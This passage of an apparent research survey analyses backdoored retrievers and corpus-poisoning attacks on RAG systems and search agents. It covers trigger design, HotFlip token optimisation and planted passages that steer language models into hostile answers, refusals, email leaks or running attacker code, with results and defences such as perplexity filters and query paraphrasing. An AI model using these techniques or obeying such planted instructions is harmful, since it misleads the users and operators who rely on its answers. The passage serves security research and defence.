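In both attacks, the victim's question contains no odd token or grammar error to trigger the backdoor. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues still discuss both alongside attacks with grammar, word and topic triggers. They classify attacks by what activates them and how the attacker selects the text to retrieve, not by whether the attacker trained or edited the retriever.

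The literature already accepts topics as triggers, even though a topic is part of a query's content and an attacker can't add it to every query, as they can with "cf". A specific question is best understood as a very narrow topic, so it can serve as a trigger too. The edited retriever also fits the usual definition of a backdoor.

If the trigger is the question's meaning, the attack should survive rewording. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword each victim query in five ways, and DisarmRAG still retrieved the instructions more than 99% of the time. The attack's success rate fell from 94% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 81% on MS MARCO, but did not fall on HotpotQA. The drop seems to come from the false passages, which rank lower after rewording because each begins with the original query and so matches the new wording less closely.

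Rewordings by a language model are probably tidier than those of real users, who leave out details or ask several things at once. The results also don't show whether the backdoor reacts to questions with a different meaning. Research on editing language models often tests both rewordings and changes in meaning. For example, *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) uses one dataset of rephrased questions and another that replaces the subject with a closely related one. For a retriever edited to react to a question about the 2018 World Cup, a change in meaning would be the same question about 2014. Dai and colleagues tested only rewordings, and Liu and colleagues tested neither. By the overlap formula, a rewording of a CareAttack target should receive only part of the change, but nobody has measured how much.

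The attacker must therefore predict what people will ask, though perhaps not the exact words. This limits the attack's reach. If each of 25 target questions made up one in 100,000 queries, the backdoor would affect one query in 4,000. That would be of little use to a spammer but could suit someone who wants to change the answer to a particular financial or medical question. One of CareAttack's target questions is whether two kinds of American retirement account are the same, and the edit leads the language model to answer incorrectly that they are.

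The attacker also has to choose the false answer in advance and get the supporting passages into the victim's collection. To calculate the edit in CareAttack, the attacker needs to know which genuine passages compete with the false ones, and without a copy of the collection would have to guess from similar text. Neither attack requires access to the victim's language model, and DisarmRAG worked on all six language models tested without the attacker knowing the system prompt.

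Finally, the victim has to adopt the edited checkpoint. Dai and colleagues give some evidence that people use retrievers modified by strangers. BGE-M3 has more than 355 fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, and one for Korean had about 85,000 downloads, though download counts don't measure how many systems rely on these versions. After a victim adopts an edited retriever, the attacker could upload new versions that target different questions, but each new target would still need its own false passages in the victim's collection.

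## Backdoored retrievers in multi-step search agents

An ordinary RAG system searches once, using the user's question. A search agent is a language model that searches several times and writes its own queries, so an attacker who backdoors its retriever can't predict most of those queries. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can still affect every round of a search, at least when the system sends the user's question along with each query. One of their triggers is the common word "author". The attack adds nothing to the document collection.

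### How a search agent works

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent. The agent reads the question, reasons about what information is still missing and writes a query. The surrounding software sends the query to the retriever and adds the results to the agent's context. The agent then reasons again and either answers or writes another query, up to a limit on the number of steps.

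In a multi-step search agent, the retrieved passages influence the next query as well as the answer. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no attacker involved. The agent was asked who founded the honky-tonk bar at the centre of John Travolta's third major film role, and it first searched for that role. One retriever returned a passage about *Urban Cowboy* that named Gilley's Club, so the agent searched for the club's founder and correctly answered Mickey Gilley. Another retriever returned a general biography of Travolta, from which the agent wrongly picked *Get Shorty*. It ran two more searches based on that mistake and gave the wrong name.

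Agents often seem to take search terms from what they have read. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to a dense-retrieval service and found that, on average, 54% of the new terms in later queries had already appeared in retrieved passages. Some of this overlap must be coincidence, since queries and passages on the same subject share vocabulary. But when retrieved passages do influence later queries, attackers can exploit that influence. *FORGE* (2026) describes how one planted document can steer an agent's research plan towards others.

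### Whether the trigger survives rewording

Xu and colleagues followed the design of Agentic-R, which sends the retriever the user's original question together with the agent's latest query. A trigger in the question is therefore present in every request. The agent's query and the passages competing for the top places still change from round to round, and the backdoor has to work with all of these combinations.

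In other systems, such as Search-R1, the retriever receives only the agent's query, so a trigger in the user's question would have to survive the agent's rewording. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the searches that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek made for 613 users. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so many of the users' words evidently never reach the search engine.

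Xu and colleagues did not test a system like this, but the result would probably depend on the trigger. An agent would be unlikely to copy the meaningless "##" into its queries, would often drop "how" when shortening a question to keywords, and would probably correct grammar errors. "Author" is more likely to be kept because it is informative, and an agent might add it when looking for whoever wrote a novel. But once the agent had the writer's name, it might search for their birthplace without using the word again.

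A trigger that survives most of the time would still lose much of its effect over several rounds. If it appears in 60% of the agent's queries, independently in each round, and always retrieves the attacker's document, that document would appear at least once in 94% of three-round searches but in every round in only 22%. In the other 78%, the agent would have at least one round without the trigger in which to find the right evidence.

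An operator could therefore weaken some triggers by sending the retriever only the agent's query, and this may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Liu, Ma and colleagues left the original question out of the retriever's input, the average share of exactly correct answers fell by 0.7 points. However, they had trained that retriever without the question, so removing the question from an existing system's input might reduce accuracy more.

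Attackers without a backdoor also face unpredictable queries. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by altering pages, such as Reddit threads, that keep appearing however the agent words its search. Attackers don't need to target such pages in the system that Xu and colleagues tested, because the question is repeated.

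### Three aims without access to the corpus

The attacker controls only the published retriever checkpoint. They can't inspect the victim's agent, but may develop the attack using a similar agent or recorded searches. They also need some knowledge of the collection's contents to train the retriever.

The first aim is to hide useful evidence. Xu and colleagues combine the usual training on clean questions with an attack loss that covers all *T* rounds of a search:

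$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{e^{s(x_t,b_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{s(x_t,d)/\tau}}$$

Here *x_t* is the triggered question joined to the agent's query in round *t*, *s* is the retriever's score, and *τ* is a constant that controls how much score differences matter. The sum in the denominator covers the passages in the training batch. This is the ordinary contrastive loss with a bad passage, *b_t*, in place of the correct one. The attacker picks *b_t* from the passages that the original retriever scored lowest for that request. The encoder thus learns to return irrelevant text when the trigger is present, with a different text for each request.

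The second aim is to return the same existing document in every round, so training uses that document as the correct result for every triggered request.

The third is to prolong the search. Xu and colleagues used recorded searches to train a separate model, the judge, to distinguish passages retrieved in earlier rounds from those retrieved just before the agent answered. The attacker can then train the retriever to return passages that the judge associates with further searching.

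The experiments used two retrievers, Contriever and a version of E5 that Liu, Ma and colleagues had tuned for search agents. For the first two aims, the tests used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. For the first aim, Xu and colleagues trained separate checkpoints for the triggers "author", "how" and "##".

All the results come from one preprint, which used one small agent model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and one collection (Wikipedia). The clean training data came from Agentic-R, which built it from HotpotQA and TriviaQA training questions and Wikipedia passages, so the backdoored retrievers were tested on questions and text similar to those in their training data. Xu and colleagues motivate the attack with curated collections of scientific papers and technical documentation, but did not test it on either.

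### Hiding the evidence

Xu and colleagues measured answer quality with F1, which here compares the words of an answer with those of the reference answer. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was "YG Entertainment" and the agent answered "JYP Entertainment". One of the two words matches, so precision and recall are both one half, and this wrong answer has an F1 of 50%. An average F1 of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the answers are right.

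The table shows F1 in percent. Each range covers the three checkpoints, one for each trigger.

| Question set and retriever | Original, clean | Backdoored, clean | "author" | "how" | "##" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 to 55.9 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 to 52.9 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 71.2 to 72.4 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
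| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 to 71.1 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 52.2 |

Adding the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points compared with clean questions on the same checkpoint. On clean questions, the backdoored retrievers scored within 1.92 points of the originals, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. F1 fell more on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, probably because HotpotQA questions require several pieces of evidence. The agent may also be able to answer more TriviaQA questions from its training, without retrieval. A larger model could answer more questions this way and might lose less F1, but that would not help with private documents, where the answer exists only in the collection.

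One TriviaQA question is about the "Georgia Peach", a nickname of the baseball player Ty Cobb. The agent answered it correctly after two searches, but when the trigger word "author" was inserted, it used all five allowed searches and reported that it had found no valid answer. The agent could rewrite its query after each failure, but the system kept sending the question with "author" in it. Xu and colleagues publish the answers and the number of searches, but not the queries. They selected this example to illustrate the attack, and it comes from a checkpoint they had modified further to evade detectors.

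### Questions that already contain "author"

The main comparison lacks a control. Xu and colleagues do not report how the original retrievers performed on questions with the trigger inserted, and a stray "author" or "how" might worsen retrieval even without a backdoor.

Another of their tests largely fills this gap by running unmodified questions that already contained "author", apparently 90 from each set, through both the original and the backdoored retrievers. With E5, the number of exactly correct answers fell from 39 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 70 to 56 on TriviaQA. Across both retrievers, F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points. The wording was the same in each comparison, so the backdoor must have caused most of the loss. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions, but F1 fell clearly in all four comparisons.

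The trigger word "author" appears in 0.8% of the questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. It may be more or less common in real searches than in these test questions. At these rates, a service with a million questions a day would receive 8,000 to 30,000 that activate the backdoor, without the attacker influencing what users type.

The operator could still miss the backdoor, even with a test set that included the trigger word. If 0.8% of questions lose 15.8 points, as TriviaQA's did with E5, average F1 falls by only 0.13 points. If 3% lose 34.7 points, as HotpotQA's did, it falls by about one point. Both drops are smaller than some of the harmless differences between checkpoints in the table. To find the backdoor, the operator would have to compare results separately for questions containing different words.

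"How" would probably affect many more users, although Xu and colleagues don't report its frequency. If 10% of questions contained it and F1 on those questions fell by 28 points, average F1 would fall by 2.8 points, which a careful operator might notice.

### One document in every round

For the second aim, Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral and used "author" as the trigger. Each search retrieved three passages per round. An attack on a search agent can succeed in one round and fail in the next, so they counted how often the article appeared at least once and how often it appeared in every round. The second, stricter measure becomes harder to satisfy as searches take more rounds.

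| Question set and retriever | F1, clean | F1, triggered | Rounds, clean | Rounds, triggered | Article in every round, triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, E5 | 57.0% | 28.1% | 2.22 | 3.00 | 100% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.6% | 26.5% | 2.23 | 3.11 | 99.8% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 71.2% | 48.7% | 1.58 | 2.50 | 100% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.5% | 46.3% | 1.61 | 2.56 | 99.9% |

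The article also ranked first in more than 99.7% of triggered rounds. It took only one of the three places, yet F1 fell about as much as when the attack was meant to hide all useful evidence. This is probably because the backdoor moves the query's vector towards the cathedral article and away from anything relevant, so the other two places also go to unhelpful passages. Agents that read more results might do better. Amani and colleagues found that DeepSeek averaged about 5 results per query and ChatGPT about 14.

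Some false answers came directly from the article. When asked about the helicopter that carries the American president, the agent answered "Marine One" without the trigger and "Leonardo da Vinci" with it, because the article mentions Leonardo. A stronger model would probably reject such an answer.

The attacker can't add instructions or false claims to the document, but could promote a page that favours a product, or an outdated medical guideline, if the collection already contained one. Xu and colleagues tested only the cathedral article, so the results provide little evidence of how well this would persuade an agent. As with a topic backdoor, counting how often each document is retrieved would probably expose the attack.

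The article also appeared in 1.8 to 2.7% of searches on clean questions, but never with the original retrievers. In most of these searches, it appeared in every round. Related words such as "writer" may have partly activated the backdoor, or the agent may have used "author" in its own queries. Either would extend the attack to questions that don't contain the trigger.

### Prolonging the search

Xu and colleagues tested the third attack at three strengths, with no practical limit on the number of searches and a different set of 1,000 questions from each source. At the strongest setting, the trigger raised the average number of searches from 2.23 to 3.97 on HotpotQA (78%) and from 1.52 to 2.85 on TriviaQA (88%). The agent's working text grew by 81 to 87%. The extra searches did not make up for the bad evidence, and F1 fell by 29 points on HotpotQA and 24 on TriviaQA.

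It is unclear how much the judge contributed. The three attack strengths are retrievers trained in different ways. The weakest learned to return passages with relatively high stopping scores, which should have shortened searches if the judge controlled their length, but searches still became 16 to 25% longer. The cathedral attack lengthened them by 35 to 59%, although it was not designed to. Unhelpful passages seem to keep the agent searching whatever their stopping score. The strongest version prolonged searches more, but it was also trained on more than twice as many attack examples as the other two.

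The backdoor adds little work to a single question, about 1.3 to 1.7 searches and 900 to 1,200 tokens (the units in which language models process text). Only seven of the 2,000 triggered searches exceeded the agent's context limit of 16,384 tokens. If 3% of a service's questions set off the backdoor, its total token use would rise by about 2.5%. An attacker would have to send many triggered questions to run up a large bill.

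Average completion time rose by 80% on HotpotQA and 126% on TriviaQA. Xu and colleagues measured these times while the system processed many questions at once, so a single user's wait might not grow by the same amount.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that makes an agent more expensive to run by drawing it into long chains of calls, but still lets it complete the task. A backdoored retriever is easier to notice because it makes the agent's answers worse as well as slower.

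## Triggered attacks that leave the encoder alone

The attack on search agents changed the retriever but not the documents. An attacker can also write passages that a clean encoder will rank highly for triggered queries. In one attack, a single planted passage reached the top five results for 96% of queries that mentioned LeBron James. These attacks don't require access to the victim's training data or checkpoint, but the attacker usually has to know which encoder the victim uses, and the passages tend to contain gibberish.

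### Passages for queries the attacker has never seen

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked clean retrievers without a trigger. Earlier attacks had tuned a passage to one query or a handful, but Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that a retriever would return for a large share of all queries, including unseen ones. They grouped similar training queries and tuned one 50-token passage to each group, so that the passage's vector had a high average inner product with the group's query vectors.

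Tuning text is awkward because an attacker can't move a word slightly towards another word, only replace it. A BERT-style encoder knows about 30,000 tokens, and testing each of them in one position would mean running the encoder 30,000 times. HotFlip, a method from 2018, offers a shortcut. The encoder first turns each token into a vector *e*. The gradient *g* is the direction in which a change to *e* would raise the score fastest. Replacing the token with one whose vector is *e′* therefore changes the score by about

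$$\Delta \approx (e'-e)\cdot g$$

Suppose *e* is (1, 1) and *g* is (2, −1). A token at (2, 0) differs from the current one by (1, −1), so the estimated gain is 3. A token at (0, 0) would lower the score by an estimated 1. One gradient calculation is therefore enough to rank every replacement. The estimates are rough because swapping a word is a large change. The attacker therefore runs the encoder on the most promising candidates and keeps the best. After many replacements, an ordinary passage becomes a jumble of words. The passage tuned to a group of basketball questions contained "bulls" and "russell" among words such as "bracelet" and "parades".

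The table shows how many test queries from Natural Questions had an attacker passage in the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several sets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

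With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack's success rate was at least 50% for every retriever. The passages made for Contriever also worked in other collections, reaching the top 20 for 94% of questions in a financial dataset. But Contriever is by far the most vulnerable of the five retrievers. Its scores depend on the length of a passage's vector as well as its direction, and the attack produced unusually long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length, the success rate of 50 passages fell from 99.4% to less than 1%.

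They also tried passages that opened with a fixed false claim. Ten of these reached Contriever's top 20 for 59.6% of queries, so they conclude that a user would see the claim after two or three searches. That assumes the user looks through all 20 results. A RAG system that uses only the top five would also retrieve the passages less often.

The attack requires many sample queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete training set, about 133,000 queries for Natural Questions. The attack is also easy to notice, because users would soon complain if a search service returned nonsense for half of its queries. Restricting the attack to a trigger makes it less conspicuous and can also reduce the number of passages needed, since the targeted queries have something in common.

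### One passage for one name

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, chose triggers that users type anyway, such as "LeBron James" or "Netflix". They tuned a single passage to rank highly for queries containing the trigger and low for others. To do this, they took *n* unrelated queries, added the trigger to a copy of each and searched for a passage *p* that maximises

$$J(p,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\text{sim}(q_j\oplus t,\,p)-\text{sim}(q_j,\,p)\right]$$

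Here *t* is the trigger, and *q_j* ⊕ *t* is a query with the trigger added. The subtracted score penalises a passage that matches every query. Phantom uses HotFlip to choose the replacements, as Zhong and colleagues did.

When the score is an inner product, *J* is the inner product of the passage's vector with the average shift that the trigger causes in the query's vector. If "LeBron James" shifts query vectors by (0, 3) on average and the passage's vector is (1, 2), the trigger raises the passage's score by 6 on average. A word that shifts them by only (0, 0.2) raises the score by 0.4, which would rarely be enough to outrank the genuine passages.

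The encoder therefore limits which triggers an attacker can use. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words from MS MARCO queries and counted a word as viable if the attack succeeded more than once. Only about half met this low standard. Names of people and brands probably work well because they largely determine what a query is about. A backdoor doesn't have this limitation, since training can make an encoder respond strongly to "how" or "##".

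The main tests used real MS MARCO queries that already contained the trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues report how often the attack failed to get the passage into the top five, and the table gives the corresponding success rates.

| Retriever | "Xbox" | "Netflix" | "LeBron James" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 89.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 52.0% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
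| DPR | 63.3% | 70.7% | 38.0% |

Each figure averages three runs of 25 queries, so gaps of about ten points could be due to chance. The attack clearly worked best on Contriever, but on every retriever one passage reached the top five for more than a third of the triggered queries. These figures don't show how much the attack affects other queries. A query about another basketball player would be a good test, because its vector probably lies close to those of queries about James.

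Chaudhari and colleagues justify the optimisation by showing that passages that only repeated the trigger never reached the top five. A fluent passage about the trigger's subject would have been a stronger baseline. Clop and Teglia's ChatGPT-written passages on Alzheimer's disease, for example, did well in a small medical collection without such optimisation.

The rest of the Phantom passage gives the language model an instruction, and for some models another tuned string helps override their safety training. With Contriever as the retriever, four small open models expressed the attacker's hostile opinion of the trigger's subject in 80 to 96% of answers. GPT-4 was less susceptible, refusing to answer only 11 to 25% of queries when the passage told it to refuse.

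BadRAG, which Xue, Zheng and colleagues published the same year, also tunes passages to triggered queries. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as concurrent work with some of the same aims.

### The test on Chat with RTX

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. An attacker could get a file onto that computer by email, without knowing what other files it holds. Nvidia doesn't disclose the program's retriever, so the researchers tuned their passages on Contriever.

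One test used the trigger "Xbox" and the small set of gaming articles that comes with the program. The planted passage ranked first, and the model gave a hostile answer. The other test used the trigger "credit" and about 50,000 emails from Enron. When the question contained "credit", the model printed the retrieved emails in full. A similar question without the word didn't retrieve the planted passage.

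This success is surprising because Phantom's passages transferred poorly between known encoders. A passage tuned on Contriever ranked in the top five 16% of the time with Contriever's fine-tuned version, and never with DPR or ANCE. Perhaps Nvidia's retriever resembles Contriever, or the two collections had few passages that could compete with the planted one. Chaudhari and colleagues give example conversations but no success rate, which shows that the attack can work on a released product but not how reliably. They reported the attack to Nvidia.

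### Tuning the trigger instead of the passage

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that keep a memory of past tasks. Each entry pairs an earlier request with what the agent did. When a new request arrives, the encoder finds the entries with the most similar requests, and the language model uses them as examples. The attacker adds a few entries in which an ordinary request contains the trigger and the recorded action is harmful, such as making a self-driving car stop suddenly.

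The trigger appears in both the new request and the planted entries. Long and colleagues' grammar backdoor also matches a feature of the query with the same feature in the passage, but they had to train the encoder to do so. AgentPoison instead searches for a phrase that the clean encoder already reacts to strongly. The search has the same goal as the formula for *J*, but varies *t* and measures distances between requests. It favours phrases that move requests far from normal ones and close to each other. It also requires the phrase to read fairly naturally and to make the language model choose the harmful action.

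If the triggered requests cluster tightly, away from everything else, a few planted entries are enough to match all of them. Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but its introduction gives 82% as the retrieval rate and 63% as the end-to-end success rate. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than one point.

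Chen and colleagues also report that the triggers work on other encoders, including one from OpenAI whose weights are not public. This is plausible because the request and the stored entry contain the same phrase, so any encoder whose embeddings reflect that phrase will place the two closer together. A Phantom passage depends more on the specific properties of one encoder.

AgentPoison requires somebody to put the trigger phrase into the request. Users won't type it by chance, which is also a problem for TrojanRAG's rare tokens. Later work often assumes that the attacker can't control requests. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, the attacker can't change what users ask. The poison arrives in the result of a tool the agent uses, and the agent's own software may then save it to memory.

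The Phantom and AgentPoison papers both call their methods backdoor attacks, although neither method plants any behaviour in a model. The triggered behaviour comes from combining an unmodified encoder with a poisoned collection. Zhou and colleagues put attacks that leave the deployed language model unchanged in a separate class, inference-phase attacks.

### Less computing and less knowledge of the victim

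Later attacks address HotFlip's slow search and its need for the encoder's weights. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by working with vectors instead of swapping words. One network learns to turn an encoder's token vectors back into text. A second, small network then alters the vectors of a chosen document so that they stay close to the originals but decode to different words. The resulting document should rank about where the original did but is useless to a reader.

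This attack takes less than two minutes per document, about a quarter of the time of the fastest HotFlip-based method. It needs no sample queries because the chosen document determines where the new one should go. It has no explicit trigger, but queries that would have retrieved the original should also retrieve the new document, so the original's subject acts rather like a topic trigger.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues report that their text has lower perplexity than HotFlip's, which would make it harder for a language-model filter to catch. The text is still not natural, though. Their example starts from a sentence about lending money for interest and ends with little more than repetitions of "to", "money" and "taxes". Repetition lowers perplexity because it is easy to predict, but it adds no meaning. They consider this acceptable because their attacker only wants to fill the results with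 useless documents. The method would be much less useful to an attacker who wants to deliver a message.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues present an attack that doesn't need the encoder's weights. They split the planted text into a payload, which contains the instruction for the language model, and a short prefix that makes the retriever return the text. They call the prefix a trigger fragment, but it is part of the document, so it is not a trigger in the sense of a query feature. Because the prefix and payload are separate, an attacker can use the same search method with any payload.

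The attacker finds the prefix by trial and error, using only the vectors that a commercial service returns for submitted text. The attacker starts with random prefixes, keeps those that bring the document closest to the target question, and makes their tokens more likely to appear in the next round. Chang and colleagues needed at most 150,000 requests to the service per question, which cost about $0.21 with one of OpenAI's encoders.

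The tests used 100 questions from each of 11 collections, with one document planted per question. Without a prefix, the payload never reached the top five. A prefix of five to ten tokens got it there almost every time in seven of the collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a set of arguments, the rate was typically above 80% with about 15 tokens. Success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made little difference. On MS MARCO, the cosine similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. This supports the idea that weak competition from genuine documents helped Phantom in the small gaming collection.

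The prefix also worked when a language model reworded the question. In tests with ten questions about a user's emails, agents often rewrote the question before searching, yet the planted email reached the top five results at least 98% of the time. How often the attacker's code ran varied far more. A single GPT-4o agent ran it in 2 to 4% of trials, while a system of several agents ran it in 72 to 80%, possibly because the agent that ran the code never saw the suspicious email.

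The attack by Chang and colleagues still requires the attacker to know the target question, at least roughly, and each question needs its own document. The attack is therefore a closer substitute for the narrow backdoors of DisarmRAG and CareAttack than for a backdoor triggered by a common word.

### What a backdoored encoder adds

The table compares these attacks with three backdoors from earlier sections. The last column shows what happens when the victim's encoder isn't the one the attacker prepared for.

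| Attack | What the attacker needs | Texts planted | How they read | With another encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Encoder weights, sample queries, corpus access | 500 for half of all queries | Jumbled words | Success below 0.5% |
| Phantom | Encoder weights, corpus access | One per trigger | Jumbled words and an instruction | 16% on a close relative, 0% on two others |
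| AgentPoison | Encoder weights, memory access, a way to alter requests | Under 0.1% of the memory | Requests with an added phrase | Reported to work |
| Chang and colleagues | Vectors from the encoder, corpus access | One per question | A few odd tokens and an instruction | 0 to 100%, depending on the pair |
| Grammar backdoor | Training data, corpus access | 10,000 | Ordinary text with mistakes | Backdoor gone |
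| DisarmRAG | A checkpoint the victim adopts, corpus access | Several per question | Plain English | Backdoor gone |
| Backdoor in the Loop | A checkpoint the victim adopts | None | Existing documents | Backdoor gone |

Attackers can often get access to a corpus more easily than control of a checkpoint, since anyone can send an email or post on a public forum. They can also add passages for new triggers at any time. Chang and colleagues count backdoored retrievers among the artificial set-ups that avoid the question of whether a retriever would return planted text. This criticism is fair for backdoors that also rely on planted text, but it doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues' attack on search agents, which plants none.

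Whether an attack needs one passage or 10,000 depends more on the trigger than on the encoder. Queries about LeBron James share a subject, so their vectors lie close together and one passage can be retrieved for all of them, whereas grammar errors occur in queries on every subject. Clop and Teglia's backdoor also needed only one document when its trigger was a topic.

Backdoors have a clear advantage because they let the planted text read more naturally. With "Xbox" as the trigger, Phantom's passage reached Contriever's top five for only 18% of queries when the tuned part was 32 tokens long, compared with 96% at 128 tokens. Those 128 tokens of gibberish are about as long as a typical Wikipedia passage in DPR's index. Chang and colleagues' attack needs far fewer tokens, and an attacker can scatter them through the document. The scattered tokens still worked at least 80% of the time on five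 of the eight encoders tested, though the rate fell to 6% on OpenAI's. DisarmRAG needs no such tokens because it edits the encoder to retrieve the planted text.

Replacing the encoder removes a backdoor but leaves the planted passages in place. The new encoder may also rank these passages highly if they are fluent and address the question, as unedited retrievers often ranked CareAttack's false passages. Optimised gibberish usually stops working on a new encoder, although Chang and colleagues' results vary widely. Prefixes made for OpenAI's encoder worked on the seven other encoders for about 71% of questions on average, while prefixes made for those encoders worked on OpenAI's for at most 30%. The rate for each pair of encoders is a multiple of ten, so each may come from only ten questions.

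An operator who fine-tunes a downloaded retriever on company data could well disable an optimised passage but leave a backdoor in place. The fine-tuned version of Contriever seldom returned the passage that Phantom had optimised on the original, whereas the CareAttack edit largely survived further training. The comparison is rough because the CareAttack edit was tested with milder training.

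## Defences that act on queries and passages

An operator can defend a retriever without inspecting or changing the encoder, by filtering the collection, rewriting queries before the search or checking the results afterwards. Query rewriting has the best published result. In a small test, it cut the grammar backdoor's success rate to the level seen with clean queries, but it should do much less against a trigger that is part of the question's meaning. Most filters look for abnormal text, so they may miss backdoor attacks that use normal text.

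### Filtering the collection

A language model such as GPT-2 assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a passage of *n* tokens, the average log-likelihood is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

and perplexity is *e* to the power −ℓ. A likelihood filter removes passages with an unusually low average.

Token optimisation produces high-perplexity passages because it picks each token for its effect on the encoder, whether or not the token fits the words before it. GASLITE's passages have a perplexity of 2,818, which means their tokens are on average about 80 times less likely than those in normal text.

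A few grammar errors hardly change a passage's perplexity, because it is averaged over all the tokens. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 35, and the attacker adds ten errors that each make a token 20 times less likely. The perplexity rises only to about 47, and ordinary passages probably differ from each other by more than that.

Long and colleagues tested this by using GPT-2 to score 210,000 Wikipedia passages, 100 passages with added errors and ten optimised passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method. The optimised passages had clearly different scores from the ordinary ones, while the scores of the passages with errors overlapped with them. They judge this from a plot and don't report how many attacker passages a given threshold would catch. Any threshold would also remove many ordinary passages, because attacker passages are so rare. Removing the least likely 1%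 of the collection would delete about 2,100 passages, of which at most 100 could be the attacker's.

Long and colleagues tested only averages across tokens. A filter that checks individual tokens might do better, since "are" after a singular subject is improbable even if it barely affects the average. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists one defence, GMTP, that uses the probabilities of masked tokens. However, a token-level filter would also flag legitimate text with mistakes, such as film reviews and forum posts.

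Another kind of corpus filter measures the length of each passage's vector. The inner product depends on length as well as direction:

$$q\cdot p=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert\cos\theta$$

When a retriever scores by dot product, a passage vector with a larger norm scores higher for every query that points in roughly the same direction. An attacker can easily exploit this to make one passage match many queries, which explains why capping the norm nearly stopped Zhong and colleagues' attack on Contriever. The cap does not help a retriever that scores by cosine similarity, which ignores the norm.

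Long and colleagues found that passages with grammar errors have vectors of ordinary length. This is plausible, because nobody optimised these passages, and the encoder can match errors in queries with errors in passages by vector direction alone. However, according to their main text, they seem to have computed the vectors for this test with GPT-2, though the wording may be loose. If they did use GPT-2, the result is not evidence about the backdoored retriever.

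Dai and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, with a threshold set from harmless instructions, on the instructions that DisarmRAG plants. The filter removed every GASLITE version and cut the retrieval of HotFlip versions from 34% to 7%. It removed none of DisarmRAG's own versions, and their success rate stayed at 94%. A check on lexical density, the share of nouns, verbs and other content words, also had no effect on DisarmRAG. After the perplexity filter removed the GASLITE instructions, the language model still gave the attacker's answer to 35% of questions, because the false passages are ordinary prose and remained in the results.

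Newer corpus attacks that use no backdoor also pass likelihood filters. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports this for documents that lead a language model to give unhelpful answers. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that lightweight filters were not enough to stop its own fluent passages.

### Rewriting the query

Paraphrasing a query may remove a trigger that lies in its wording. Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase their faulty WebQuestions queries, then searched with the paraphrases. The figures match those for their smaller collection of 210,000 passages with 100 attacker passages.

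| Queries | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@25 | ASR@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.64% | 1.43% |
| With errors | 6.59% | 8.71% | 11.76% | 15.26% |
| With errors, then paraphrased | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.44% | 1.33% |

Paraphrasing removed the whole effect. The rates were slightly lower than for clean queries, but the gap at *k* = 50 was only two of about 2,000 test questions.

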